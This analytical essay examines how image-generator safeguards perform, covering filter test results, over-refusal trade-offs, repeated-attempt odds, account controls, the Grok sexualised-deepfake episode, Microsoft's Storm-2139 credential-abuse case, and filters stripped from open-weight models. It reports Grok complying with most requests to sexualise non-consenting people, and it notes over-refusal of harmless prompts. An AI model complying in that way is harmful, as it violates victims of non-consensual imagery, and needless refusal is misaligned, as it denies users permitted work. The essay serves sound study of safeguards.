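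The two modes would differ much more with the filters off. Someone with full access in the weaker sense of unfiltered prompting would get a violating picture from more than one in five of these prompts in instant mode and from about one in fifteen in thinking mode. The model's trained tendency to choose a safe picture remains when a provider relaxes the filters for a customer, but whether it would survive retraining by someone who owns the weights is a separate question.

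### What a blocked request proves

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026 and reported the results by category. Each prompt in this test had one of three outcomes. The user received a safe picture, received nothing because the filters had blocked the request or the picture, or received a picture that broke the rules. These are some of the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release:

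| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

Images 2.5 may be a little safer than its predecessor, Images 2.0, but the difference could be due to chance. Images 2.0 showed a violating picture for 1.64% of the same prompts, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference on this measure, overall or in any category. In the sexual category the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52%, but those percentages match a set of 193 prompts, which would mean that failures fell from four to one.

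The September test was apparently harder than the April one, since Images 2.0 scored 0.87% in April and 1.64% in September. These percentages depend as much on how deceptive the test prompts are as on the filters, so the difference between April's 0.87% and the 1.09% doesn't show that the filters have deteriorated.

The sexual category differs from the others. Nine out of ten sexual prompts were blocked, whereas most political prompts produced a harmless picture. We can't tell from the block rate how many of the sexual prompts would have produced sexual pictures without the filters, because a prompt filter stops a request before there is any picture to judge. The model might have drawn a clothed person or a blur instead. OpenAI labels a blocked request "unsafe generation blocked", but defines the label as a prompt that its moderation system blocked, with no image shown.

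There is good evidence that the difference matters. To train its classifier for DALL·E 3, OpenAI first labelled each picture as sexual or not according to whether a text filter had flagged the prompt. It later had to clean up these labels because flagged prompts had produced enough harmless pictures to confuse the classifier.

Based on the September results, the share of these sexual prompts that would produce a violating picture without filters could be anywhere from 0.5%, if every blocked request would have turned out harmless, to 89.6%, if none would have. The true share is probably nearer the top, but the test doesn't establish that. April's test avoided this problem because OpenAI graded the pictures before applying the filters, but the card doesn't break those results down by category. Neither card shows how much protection against sexual images would be lost without the filters.

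### Recall depends on the kind of harm

The filters look weaker in tests by outsiders, largely because the researchers looked for different things. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers pictures that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as a forged record or a diagram of a dangerous procedure, even though they may contain nothing that looks shocking. The team sent 669 requests for such pictures to 11 image generators, which refused 2.45% of them on average. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%.

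This is compatible with OpenAI's 96.1%, because OpenAI counted violations of its own policies, while Zhu and colleagues used their own definition of harm, and a provider might choose to allow some of the requests. But the results follow a similar pattern, since wrongdoing was also the category with the most failures in the table above.

Zhu and colleagues then gave 500 of the harmful pictures to separate safety detectors, of the kind a smaller company might put around a model. The five purpose-built detectors caught between 1.6% and 44.0% of the pictures from the image alone. One of them, Meta's Llama Guard 4, went from 14.6% to 43.0% when it could also read the prompt. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, caught 62.6% when the researchers gave it a broad safety policy, and 90.8% when they broke the judgment into narrower questions, such as whether the picture's layout helped someone do harm.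 It raised no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures of the same types. Much of the weakness therefore seems to lie in what developers have taught filters to look for, and better instructions can fix some of it.

Uploaded pictures are another weak point. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 660 harmless and harmful pictures with nine editing instructions and sent all 5,940 combinations to image editors from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. When the instruction was harmful, Google's editor refused 87.1% of the time and OpenAI's 81.6%. When the picture was harmful but the instruction was neutral, such as a request to adjust the brightness, the refusal rates were 24.2% for Google's editor and 22.4% for OpenAI's.

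Whether a service should refuse to brighten a violent picture is debatable, as the researchers admit. It is more worrying that when the instruction was harmful, whether the picture was also harmful made almost no difference. OpenAI's editor allowed 18.5% of harmful edits to harmless pictures and 18.3% of harmful edits to harmful ones. The filters in both editors also blocked about a fifth of requests to blur or tone down a harmful picture.

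Sexual content was the exception. Across all nine instructions, OpenAI's editor allowed 60.4% of edits to the harmless pictures in that category but only 14.8% of edits to the harmful ones, so it was taking the picture into account. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because developers have been building nudity detectors for much longer than detectors for, say, hateful imagery. Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor, which blocked very little else, stopped 61.9% of edits to sexual pictures. The open-weight version of Qwen blocked nothing when the researchers ran it on their own machines.

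These models were from 2025, and OpenAI now checks the picture and the instruction together, so its current editor may do better. But someone who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate can start from an innocent photograph, in which a nudity detector will find nothing. The protection has to come from checking the instruction and the finished image.

### The price in refused requests

OpenAI's clearest figures on over-refusal are from March 2025, so they describe an older system. For image generation in GPT-4o, OpenAI measured how often the system avoided producing a picture that broke the rules (a safe-output score) and how often it accepted a request that the rules allowed (a correct-acceptance score). It measured both first with the prompt and output filters alone, then with the chat model also able to refuse requests before they reached the image generator.

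| Source of the test requests | Safe output, before and after adding chat refusals | Correct acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 |

On the outside testers' requests, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. That is worthwhile only if the extra harm prevented is severe. One should expect this from the third or fourth filter in a row, because the earlier filters have already caught the easy violations and each new one adds false alarms.

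The price is much lower with requests that resemble real use, where wrongful refusals rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%. Most people would never notice this. The cost falls on the minority whose work takes them close to the line, especially where violence is concerned. On the outside testers' requests for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, correct acceptance dropped from 0.917 to 0.795, so the system ended up refusing about a fifth of what it should have allowed. (Oddly, the safe-output score was worst on the realistic requests. OpenAI doesn't explain why.)

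Providers sometimes over-refuse deliberately. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generation, it didn't let users edit realistic pictures of children. It built a classifier to recognise these pictures and tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. The classifier correctly labelled 97% of the children but only 77.6% of the adults, and one in five of the pictures it labelled as children were of something else. The test set contained more children than adults, so this share would presumably be higher among ordinary uploads. The choice is easy to defend because the rule is meant to protect children, even if it also blocks some edits to pictures of adults.

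In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested several companies' models for over-refusal. They wrote harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one for a tutorial on blowing things up in the video game Minecraft, and matched them with harmful ones. Models that were safer on the harmful prompts generally also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical).

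DALL·E 3 was much stricter in ChatGPT than through the API. It refused 51.7% of the harmless prompts in ChatGPT and 18.5% through the API, but it also responded safely to more of the harmful prompts in ChatGPT, 82.5% compared with 67.4%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter policies in ChatGPT because it serves the general public. They chose prompts that were likely to provoke refusals, so 51.7% is not an estimate of the refusal rate in everyday use.

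Safety on harmful prompts correlates strongly with refusal of harmless ones, but the trade-off isn't inevitable. A provider with a given filter has to choose between allowing more harmful prompts and refusing more harmless ones, but a better filter can reduce both errors. Google's Imagen 3 refused more of the harmless prompts than DALL·E 3 did through the API (29.1%) and was also less safe on the harmful ones (57.5%). In ChatGPT, DALL·E 3 refused 74% of the harmless prompts about illegal activities and 67% of the harmful ones, which suggests that it was reacting to alarming words.

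Newer models still wrongly refuse some requests. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for people who design interactive stories, GPT Image 2 refused to draw a game map for an escape from a mental hospital.

### Repeated attempts

A failure rate of 0.87% sounds reassuring, but a user can try more than once. If each attempt fails to be stopped with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one violating picture in $n$ attempts is

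$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At 0.87% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 58%. At the rates from the April test, a misuser reaches an even chance of success after 3 attempts with no filter, 14 with the prompt filter, 25 with the output filter and 80 with both. The filters make a misuser work much harder, and a casual one would probably give up long before 80 attempts, but they don't make success unlikely for someone willing to spend an afternoon trying.

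Real attempts aren't independent, though. The 0.87% is an average over many prompts, some of which the filters would always stop and some of which they would often let through. If 1% of prompts succeeded 87% of the time and the rest never did, the average would still be 0.87%, but someone who picked a prompt at random and sent it 100 times would have only a 1% chance of ever succeeding. So 58% overestimates the chance of success for a user who just repeats the same request.

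It may be too low for a user who learns from each refusal and changes the request. Even repeating the same request sometimes works. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* reports that some models refused harmless prompts at first but accepted them on a second or third attempt. Security researchers reported in October 2026 that people could still get round the safeguards on recent OpenAI and Google image models, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

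Account bans change the sum because a blocked attempt then costs the user something. In the April test the filters caught 658 of 685 violations, so about 24 violating attempts fail for each one that succeeds. Suppose the provider closes an account at the third violation it catches. The chance that the user gets a violating picture before then is

$$1 - \left(\frac{658}{685}\right)^3 \approx 0.11$$

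That is 11%, compared with 58% for a user who can make 100 attempts undisturbed. On average the ban would come after about 14 of these adversarial requests. (The limit of three is invented, and a real provider would have to set it with some care, since false alarms count towards it too. A horror illustrator could reach it in a morning.)

The calculation assumes that a banned user stays away. Someone who opens a new account after each ban, using five accounts in all, has about a 45% chance of success, so the new accounts undo most of the effect of the bans.

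## Does limiting who may use a model prevent misuse?

Bans do little against someone who can open a new account in a minute, so much depends on how hard it is to get an account. Providers can make it harder with waiting lists, fees, identity checks and limits on age and location, and they can cap how many pictures each account makes. In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing sexualised pictures of real people in huge numbers, and xAI's first visible response was to charge for the feature.

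### Keeping people out and making them identifiable

Account controls can block people from using a model or record the identities of those who use it. Blocking works regardless of people's attitudes, but recording deters only those who worry about what the provider will do with the record.

A waiting list gives the provider time to improve its filters, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2, but unless staff choose whom to admit, harassers get access as quickly as everyone else. An age limit protects children as users and may stop some teenagers from making fake nudes of their classmates, but it doesn't stop adults from making fake nudes. A location limit lets a provider follow each country's law. It depends on where the user is, or appears to be, so it doesn't protect a person in a country that bans fake nudes from a user in a country that allows them.

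Requiring payment by card keeps out people who won't pay and makes those who do easier to trace. An identity document makes users even easier to trace, but it intrudes more on the privacy of honest users. Rate limits, which cap an account's requests over a given period, neither keep people out nor help trace them, but they slow down anyone who repeatedly tries to get past a filter.

xAI had reasoned along these lines before the trouble began. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canadian privacy law, quotes an internal assessment in which xAI explained why it limited what people could do without logging in. Bad actors who wanted more would have to use "a verifiable Grok User account", which xAI could then shut. The company rated the periodic generation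 of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk. According to the Commissioner, it didn't consider that a large number of users might make them.

### The flood

By the end of 2025, people could use Grok's image model in three ways. They could tag the @Grok account in a public thread on X, the social network under the same ownership, and Grok would post the picture as a public reply. They could also use a chatbot built into X, or Grok's own website or app, which xAI ran separately. Pictures made in the last two ways stayed private unless the user shared them.

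On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took the user to Grok's website, so anyone could start editing a stranger's photo with one click.

Users were soon asking @Grok to undress women and children in photographs. On 28 December the account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two young girls, and xAI and X say they began investigating that day. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

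Two groups of researchers have carefully estimated how many of these were sexual. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group counted 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%, and scaled this up to about 3 million out of 4.6 million.

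Chance can't explain the gap, because a sample of 20,000 estimates a share to within a percentage point. The definitions differ, as the Center counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither figure is a count of NCII, since some of the pictures may have shown imaginary people or users who wanted pictures of themselves. The Center's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is much less certain, because it is based on only 101 such images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age from a picture would widen it.

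Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted Grok's output for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. Over the same period, the five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. Most of Grok's output therefore can't have been misuse that moved over from those websites. Making the images easy, free and visible seems to have drawn in many people who hadn't made them before, and account controls have the best chance of stopping these people.

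Rate limits restrain a person who wants thousands of pictures, but they are unlikely to stop a large number of people who each want one or two. Grok's image features on X had been free with daily limits, and users made 4.4 million images in nine days, or about 490,000 a day. Even if each account could make only one picture a day, that would take 490,000 accounts, less than 6% of the daily users X reported in Canada alone.

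### The paywall

xAI dates the next change to 8 January. By the 9th, @Grok was telling people who asked for a picture that image generation was "currently limited to paying subscribers". The purpose, as DW reported it, was to prevent anonymous users from abusing the tool. Subscribers had card details on file, so xAI could in theory identify the ones who misused it, and Musk had already warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

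Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that this wasn't convincing, because people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. He also objected that the paywall could at best help find an offender after the picture had been made, and that it left the model unchanged. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that X had turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service".

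Users had turned photographs from the profile of Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, into explicit pictures. She objected more directly, saying that many of the accounts responsible already belonged to verified users. Her experience may not be typical, but the people who tagged @Grok made their requests publicly under their own account names, and many of them evidently weren't afraid of leaving a record.

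The paywall also covered only part of the service. Tech Brew (2026) reported on 9 January that The Verge had found that the "Edit image" option still worked for people who hadn't paid. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made pictures without a subscription.

Even so, Conger and colleagues found that the limit significantly reduced the number of images on X, and the content of the images also changed. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reported that 53% of the @Grok images sampled from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. The non-profit's follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), put the share below 10% on 13 and 14 January.

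A paywall should cut the number of requests, but there is no obvious reason why it should change so drastically what the remaining users get. The likelier explanation is another measure that xAI says it took on 8 January, when it stopped @Grok from responding to prompts for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. If that is right, a prompt restriction did much of the work for which the paywall might otherwise get the credit. (Some users may also have got bored, or taken fright when governments started to investigate.)

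### The block on revealing clothing

On 14 January X announced that users, including subscribers, could no longer use the Grok account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. In countries where such images are illegal, X also blocked all users from generating them through the Grok account and the chatbot built into X.

The block mostly worked on the public account. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January @Grok was largely ignoring requests to put women in bikinis, though it still drew them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's website and app continued to let people make sexual content privately.

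AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. It is unclear how many of these showed real people, and Musk has defended letting Grok draw partial nudity of imaginary adults. But the researchers found that users could still get sexualised images of real individuals through the website instead of X. When Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, asked Grok for a sexual image the next day, the chatbot refused and said xAI had blocked such content. A single refusal is weak evidence that the block works, and the chatbot's account of its own safeguards is even weaker evidence.

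In a more informative test by Reuters, nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person hadn't consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 requests.

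The drop from 82% to 67% could be chance in samples this small, and Reuters couldn't determine its cause. The second round still reflects worse on xAI, because the new measures had been in place for two weeks by then. xAI and X later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that on 14 January they had extended the block to all users of the chatbot inside X and of Grok's website and app, but if they did, the block didn't work very well.

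The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one. Since the same people were asking each time, account controls can't explain the difference. Filters and the model determine whether a service refuses a particular request.

### What had changed by the autumn

X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner noted that the baseline for this reduction was unclear. AI Forensics had measured a larger improvement on the public account in January, though the two may not have been counting the same thing. xAI supplied no figures on how well its measures had worked on the website and app.

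By the time the Commissioner published these findings on 11 June, xAI had extended the paywall to parts of the website and app. People who didn't pay could no longer generate images in the Imagine section, but they could still generate a limited number in the ordinary chat section. xAI also said it had become better at rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing and at recognising minors. The Commissioner welcomed the new safeguards but concluded that the companies hadn't shown them to be effective.

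The same month, WIRED went through hundreds of public links to pictures and videos on Grok's website and found dozens that sexualised real women, including celebrities and a politician. Some were photorealistic. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. Creations there are private by default, so no one can tell from the links how much more there was. Researchers did tell WIRED that the filters xAI had added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and fewer such images were appearing on X.

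Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's new measures "a welcome development" but kept the case open. The investigation concerns only X, though Grok is also available elsewhere. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports the regulator's warning that the law restricted what it could do about standalone chatbots. Ofcom therefore had the least power over the standalone version of Grok, which had the weakest limits.

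On 14 October, an update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, which include intimate image abuse and CSAM. Ofcom set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful material, without making a finding on them. It had discovered that accounts with no proof of age could, in certain circumstances, open pornography that X had placed behind an age check, and X had fixed the fault. The fault did not directly involve Grok, but it shows that age limits can also have loopholes the company hasn't noticed.

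The case was still open in early December 2026. Ofcom had announced no provisional finding against X and had promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

### Why one open entrance matters so much

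For someone who knows all the ways into a model, the restrictions on it are only as strong as the weakest of them. Let $c_i$ be the total cost of making a forbidden picture through entrance $i$, counting money, effort and the risk of getting caught. A person who only wants the picture will pay

$$\min(c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_n)$$

On 9 January xAI began requiring a subscription and a name on file to use the public account, which had been free. The edit button was still one click away, so misusing the model took hardly more effort than before. Further restrictions on the public account would not have changed that.

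xAI seems to have underrated this problem. It told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that @Grok had needed no privacy assessment of its own because the account was merely "an alternative means of access" to services that already existed. As a description of the software, this may well be accurate. But a provider that thinks of its entrances as interchangeable has all the more reason to put the same checks on each of them, ideally at the point where all the requests reach the model.

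The ways of using Grok differed in one important respect, and on this point the Commissioner had the stronger argument. @Grok published its pictures in the thread, where the victim and everyone else could see them. A picture made on the website stayed private until the user posted it on X or shared a link to it. That extra step is small, but it may make the harassment feel less like joining in a joke. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that earlier nudifying tools had never had Grok's distribution or ease of use. Closing public access therefore did some good even while private access stayed open. It reduced public humiliation more than the making of pictures, and it probably worked best on casual users who never looked for another way to make them.

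The value of payment depends on who is paying. Suppose a subscription costs $f$, the user believes there is a probability $q$ of being traced and punished, and the punishment would be as bad as losing an amount $L$. Payment deters the user if

$$f + qL > B$$

where $B$ is what the pictures are worth to them. X's subscription cost St. Clair $8 a month. Take a user who would pay $20 for the pictures and regards punishment as equivalent to losing $5,000. If they put the chance of punishment at one in a thousand, the total cost is $13 and they go ahead. If they put it at one in a hundred, the cost is $58 and they don't. (Apart from the fee, the numbers are invented.)

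Apart from the price, requiring payment deters only people who fear being traced. A monthly fee is the same for one picture or a thousand, so it is most likely to put off someone who wants a single picture on impulse, along with the many people who want something harmless like a birthday card, and least likely to put off a persistent harasser. People who fear being traced may prefer a tool that keeps no records.

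That fear is realistic only if the provider acts on its records. X says it suspended accounts for repeated or egregious violations and reported some to the police. By 6 March it had also removed 126 posts containing CSAM or NCII after reports from users in Canada. Canada accounts for a small part of X's audience, and most of the millions of pictures may not have met X's definitions of either category. Still, so few removals suggest that someone who made one of these pictures in January could reasonably have expected nothing to happen.

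### When the account belongs to someone else

Grok's paywall failed partly because people could bypass it. An identity check can fail even when the provider verifies a customer correctly, if somebody else then uses that customer's account.

Microsoft alleges that this happened to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models, and to other AI services. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes them as part of a network the company calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, members used customers' login credentials exposed in public sources to enter the customers' accounts, altered what the services could do, and resold the access with instructions for making prohibited images, including NCII of celebrities.

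Microsoft divides the network into people who created the tools, people who adapted and supplied them (often at several levels of service and price), and people who made the pictures. A few skilled people had turned a difficult break-in into something others could buy, so the final users didn't need to steal anything or understand how the tools worked. An anonymous tipster told Microsoft's lawyers that one such resale operation had more than 3,500 users, but the tipsters were trying to blame each other, so the number may not be reliable.

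For the provider, stolen credentials are worse than an anonymous account. The requests come from the account of a business that the provider has vetted and perhaps trusts with looser filters, and the records point to that business instead of the person responsible. But Microsoft says the group had to make deliberate efforts to get past its safeguards even with stolen credentials, so the filters were still an obstacle after the account check had failed.

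The lawsuit had some effect. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network depended on. When the court papers became public in January 2025, members began to accuse one another, and some published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. On 27 February, Claims Journal (2025) reported that Microsoft had named four members in an amended complaint, one each in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company had identified two more in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It also said it was preparing to refer cases to the police in several countries.

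Microsoft called the effect on the network's members a powerful deterrent. Their quarrelling suggests that they feared exposure, which is what tracing is supposed to achieve, but it doesn't show how many stopped or how many of their buyers found another supplier. A provider can act sooner than a court if it notices that a customer's account is suddenly producing sexual images. It can then cancel the stolen credentials, although the customer's own software will also stop working until somebody installs new ones.

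## What is left of the safeguards once someone holds the weights?

Microsoft could cancel stolen credentials because the models were running on its own computers. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs no credentials, and no company can refuse their requests. They run the denoising loop themselves, so they can choose not to run any filter that is separate software.

Some people who hold the weights choose to keep the safeguards. A school that installs an image model for its pupils will want an output filter, because a harmless prompt can occasionally produce a nude, and the filter will work as well there as it would on a website. But the developer can no longer impose the filter on someone who doesn't want it. Victims of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) depend on that power, because the picture harms them rather than the person who makes it.

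### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's code and weights to the public in August 2022, when OpenAI was still admitting people to DALL·E 2 from a waiting list. The software included an output filter called the safety checker, which ignored the prompt and looked only at the finished picture. It used CLIP to turn the picture into a list of numbers, $v$. It then compared $v$ with similar lists, $c_1$ to $c_k$, which stood for a fixed set of sexual concepts, and flagged the picture if it came too close to any of them:

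$$\cos(v, c_i) > \tau_i \quad \text{for at least one } i$$

Here cos measures how similar two lists are, and $\tau_i$ is the threshold for concept $i$.

The checker was still in use four years later. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the non-profit AI Forensics, describes it as flagging sexually explicit images. It did not check for gore or forged news photographs. It also could not detect whether a nude showed a real person, so it treated non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) the same as a picture of an imaginary adult.

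As Zheng and colleagues explain, once a model's code and weights are public, users can run it without a checker of this kind. Stability AI could still require filters on DreamStudio, its own website, and tighten them there. Everywhere else, safeguards on the same model were voluntary, and the company could not tighten them.

### Ten safeguards at three levels of access

The API column below describes the usual practice of large providers such as OpenAI and Google, and individual contracts may differ.

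| Safeguard | Hosted website | API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset prompts | Provider can impose them | Rare, though a customer can add a menu to its own app | None, unless the user builds a menu |
| Prompt filter | Compulsory | Compulsory, sometimes adjustable | Optional |
| Output filter | Compulsory | Compulsory, sometimes adjustable | Optional |
| Rate limit | Per user | Per customer, usually higher | Only the speed of the hardware |
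| Logging | Provider can see every request | Provider can see requests, but often not who made them | None that the developer can see |
| Account ban | Possible, but the user may return | Possible, but may cut off a whole business | No account to ban |
| Later correction | Reaches everyone at once | Reaches every customer of that model | Reaches only people who install it |
| Withdrawal | Ends use | Ends use | Ends official downloads, but copies still work |
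| Training-data filtering | Remains | Remains | Remains until someone retrains the model |
| Concept erasure | Remains | Remains | Remains until someone retrains the model |

Preset prompts disappear because a menu belongs to the web page, and a downloaded model responds to any text.

Someone who holds the weights can turn off the prompt and output filters, as users could with Stable Diffusion's checker. They can also turn off safeguards that act during denoising, like DALL·E 3's steering away from sexual content, because these don't change the weights. In Yang and colleagues' tests of Alibaba's Qwen editor, for example, only the hosted version blocked anything.

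The missing rate limit matters even if the developer has built a safeguard into the weights. Suppose such a safeguard has cut the chance of a forbidden picture to one in 1,000 attempts, and the user's computer makes a picture every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one forbidden picture in a day is

$$1 - 0.999^{8640} \approx 0.9998$$

A failure rate of one in 1,000 would be respectable on a hosted service, where the provider can stop people who keep trying, but on a private computer it only delays the user. (The figure is invented, and the true chance of eventually succeeding would be lower if some prompts never worked.)

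Without logs, the developer can count downloads but can't see what people generate. No one compares uploaded photographs with known CSAM or notices when one person keeps making the same kind of request. The police can still investigate, but they usually have to start from a picture that somebody has shared or found. The developer also can't measure how well its safeguards are working. OpenAI could report how often it flagged images in the DALL·E 2 preview, but nobody can calculate that rate for images made on private computers.

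A website that distributes models can ban a user's account, which prevents further downloads from that account but does not affect models already on the user's disk.

Once a model's weights are public, later corrections reach only the users who install them. When OpenAI added an output filter for public figures to DALL·E 3, the filter applied to every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, and a business that wants to avoid embarrassment will probably install it, but people who want the pictures it blocks have good reason to keep the old one.

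Training-data filtering and concept erasure still work after someone downloads the weights, because both affect what the weights can produce. Retraining can in principle undo both, and only one person has to do it, since they can publish the altered weights for others to use. This is already common with language models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

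### Why nobody can recall a released model

When OpenAI retired DALL·E 3, its customers lost the model whether they agreed or not. To withdraw a downloaded model, the developer would need every holder to delete it. If $N$ people have copies and each of them independently complies with probability $d$, the chance that no copy survives is $d^N$. With 1,000 copies and 99% compliance, this is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

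or about one in 23,000. A single surviving copy can supply everyone else, and popular models have far more than 1,000 holders.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai announced that it would ban image models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. The Oxford Internet Institute welcomed the decision in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, since it meant that all 35,000 deepfake models in the institute's study would come down. But Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing the models, and other users spent that time organising an archive.

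404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that by July these users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. A few had plausible innocent uses, such as satire of Vladimir Putin, but the vast majority depicted female celebrities.

The ban partly worked. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinić, two researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models, so the ones that 404 Media traced to Hugging Face were at most a tenth of the total. There may be more copies elsewhere, and nobody can count those on private disks. The people who re-uploaded the models also gave them uninformative names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. Withdrawing a model can therefore hide it from people who aren't looking very hard, which may be worth doing, but anyone who kept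 a copy can still use it.

A developer that starts with a hosted service can release the weights later, but it can't take them back afterwards. That is a good reason to test a model thoroughly before release. But researchers and small companies that need the weights also lose something while they wait, so the fact that release is permanent doesn't settle whether to release them.

### Open-weight models put back online

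People can generate forbidden pictures without holding the weights if someone who has them puts the model on a website. Hugging Face makes this easy. It distributes models for download and also hosts "Spaces", small web apps that let visitors run a model in the browser. In July 2026 it had over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces. Its rules prohibit sexual content created without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors.

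Bouchaud and Semenzin investigated whether anything enforced those rules. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They then had a language model, GLM-5.2, look for moderation in the source code of the Spaces that produced images or video. According to a US senator's letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), nearly 500 were reviewed. Only 3% showed evidence of a check on the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Most of those that checked the output used Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

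Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that the language model may have misread some of the code. The review would also have missed any filter outside a Space's own code, such as one run by an external service that the Space sent requests to. And a missing filter hardly matters if the model can't generate explicit images or the Space only sharpens old photographs.

Researchers took the models behind the nine Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest for image editing, gave each one an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, and asked it in plain words to undress her. Seven complied. Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

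Bouchaud and Semenzin say that they prompted the nine models, though some accounts describe this as a test of nine Spaces. The result therefore shows what the models would draw, which could differ from what a visitor to each Space would have received, but the code review makes it unlikely that many of the Spaces had a filter. Nine models are too few to conclude much from about the rest of the platform, but they were the highest-ranked, so a visitor looking for an image editor would probably have found them first. Using a synthetic picture avoided harming a real woman and probably didn't affect the result much, because a model that edits a convincing artificial face will normally edit a photograph too.

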